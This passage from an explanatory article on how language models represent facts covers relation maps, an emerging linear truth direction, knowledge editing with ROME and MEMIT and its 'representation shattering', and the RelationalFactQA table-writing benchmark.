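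Some of the maps were interchangeable. For example, three relations concerned the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each of their maps was right about 65% of the time on entities from any of the three. The occupation map did better than the characteristic map on characteristics. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than specific relations. They saw similar groups of interchangeable maps in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Some overlaps come from shared tokens rather than shared meaning. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective.

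The maps also compress well. Separate maps for 47 relations take about 788 million parameters, but a shared structure with fewer than a million gave more right answers. This doesn't show that GPT-J stores its facts in so little space, because the maps were fitted from outside the model and the entity vectors still come from the full model. The shared structure could produce a working map for a new relation only if it had been trained on a nearly equivalent one, except for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", where it reached 96% accuracy on relations left out of training.

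In a table of random facts, a mapping from people to their birth cities would not help find their home cities, even if both columns used the same list of cities. A real model can use one stored property, such as "France", to help answer questions about a person's nationality, language and birthplace. It may therefore need to store fewer facts than the table has cells.

### False statements in the training text

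An invented table is true by definition, and the training text always agrees with it unless the experimenter adds contradictions. Real text contains mistakes, rumours and fiction. Several research groups have found that language models still separate true from false statements along one or a few directions in their internal vectors. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a toy model of how this separation could arise.

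Each training sequence contains two facts, such as "Mara Voss, Princeton, Tobias Voss, Lyon". With probability ρ both values are correct, and otherwise both are random. A wrong city for Mara Voss is therefore a warning that the city for Tobias Voss will be unreliable too. If there are many possible values, a model that recognises false sequences can lower its average loss on the second value by

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

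bits. This is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even with that small gain, a one-layer transformer trained with ρ = 0.99 and 512 entities came to represent true and false sequences differently. It learned the right values within about 1,000 training batches, and after about 7,500 batches a linear probe could suddenly separate the two kinds of sequence. At about the same time, the model began to give less probability to its stored value for the second person whenever the first fact was false.

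The truth signal depends on the lookup the model has already learned. In a simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, the name "Mara Voss" adds a vector for Princeton, the city the model has learned to associate with that name, and the token "Princeton" adds roughly the opposite vector. The two vectors largely cancel when the text gives the right city, but not when it gives Lyon, so the combined vector is longer for the wrong city.

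The transformer then rescales the vector to a fixed length. After a true statement, little is left in the vector besides the prediction for the next person, so rescaling amplifies that prediction. After a false one, other components take up much of the length, so the prediction is weaker. A proof shows that in this simplified model, no linear probe could separate true from false statements without the rescaling.

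The explanation assumes that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 articles, annotators marked two events in the same article as false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, rather than whether its statements are true. For example, "The bridge did not collapse" can be a true sentence about an event labeled "false".

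The researchers also trained small transformers on real facts, mixing in false versions in the same way, and again the lookup came before the truth direction. For Llama 3 8B, which had trained on ordinary text, they used statements about the languages people speak:

- The right answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.
- In the middle and late layers, a linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy.
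- Moving the vectors in one layer toward the average for true statements generally made the right answer more likely, even after false sentences.

Llama has a truth direction that affects its answers, at least for this kind of fact. The tests don't show that it computes this direction by cancellation, and the researchers think real models are unlikely to do so. In the toy model, "true" means only the value that usually follows a name in training, so if most of the text repeated the same mistake, the model would treat that mistake as true.

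### Ambiguous names, several values and changing facts

In bioS, each name matches exactly one row. In real text, several people can share a name, and one person can appear as "Mara Voss", "M. Voss" and "Dr. Voss". The model has to identify the person from context before it can retrieve any facts about them. Real names can also hint at the answer, as they did in the early tests of BERT.

In real data, many cells hold more than one value. If Mara Voss has worked for two companies and the text mentions them equally often, even a model that knows both has an average loss of at least 1 bit, because it can't predict which one comes next. A loss above zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is missing a fact.

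Values also change over time. A person's employer, for example, depends on the date. Without the date, two biographies that name different employers seem to contradict each other, even if both were true when written.

### Changing one cell

*Knowledge editing* methods replace a single fact by changing a model's weights directly. In a table of independent facts, the correct result of an edit is easy to define. If Mara Voss's birth city changes to Lyon, every other cell should stay the same. With real facts, changing one can require changing others. If Halden Shipping moves its headquarters, for example, its employees may get a new work city.

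When one fact is edited, it is often unclear which other facts should change. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that transfers Michael Jordan's 1998 award for most valuable player to Reggie Miller, which leaves open whether Jordan's team should still have reached the finals that year. Even when the consequences are clear, models can fail to apply them. Rydel points to benchmarks in which language models repeat an edited fact but don't update the answers that depend on it.

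In their ring-shaped worlds, Nishi and colleagues tested ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. They replaced the right neighbor of one entity with another entity from the same ring. If the new entity was one position away from the correct one, accuracy on an unrelated ring fell by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 67 points when it was two positions away, and by about 75 when it was three or four away. Edits that corrected a mistake the model had made also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average.

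Before an edit, the model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring in the right order. Damaging edits distorted this ring, which the researchers call *representation shattering*. Across the corrective edits, the amount of distortion closely predicted the loss of accuracy (R² = 0.905).

In an independent table, no wrong value is closer to the right one than any other, so an experiment on such a table couldn't have revealed this effect of distance. But the structure of the data may not be the only cause. A longer jump along the ring probably also requires a larger change to the weights, and that alone could do more damage. The researchers consider their evidence for a causal link strong but don't claim to have proved it.

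They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, where the vectors for the months also form a ring. Using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, they inserted 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as "August comes eight months after January." The further the false month was from the right one, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on MMLU-Redux, a test unrelated to the calendar.

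### Writing out a whole table

Researchers usually test a model's knowledge one fact at a time. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could write whole tables of real facts from memory. The answers to its 696 questions average 27 rows and 5 columns. GPT-4.1 scored highest on complete rows, at 24.7%, but it scored 65% on individual values regardless of row. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

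A model that gets each of five cells right with 65% probability, independently of the others, would get only about 12% of rows completely right, so the low score for rows doesn't by itself show that tables are especially hard. Better evidence comes from varying the number of columns. When Satriani and colleagues asked for more attributes at once, accuracy on any one of them, such as the state a county belongs to, fell from 100% with one attribute to 20% with fifty.

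Some of the missing facts were still in the model. In one three-column table, a model gave the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles, but it gave the correct figure, 9,224, when prompted about that county alone. The benchmark accepts numbers within 10% of the right one, so it would count 8,500 as correct.

Questions that combine two tables are a form of chain, and they were harder. GPT-4.1's average of the two scores fell from 0.85 on plain lists to 0.46 on these questions, although the test included only ten plain lists. The researchers left out facts that change quickly, and including them would have made the task even harder.

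Models trained on bioS can write six values in a row almost perfectly, but their training text has the same form. Web pages seldom list fifty attributes of every county, so part of the drop in accuracy on wider tables may come from the unfamiliar format.
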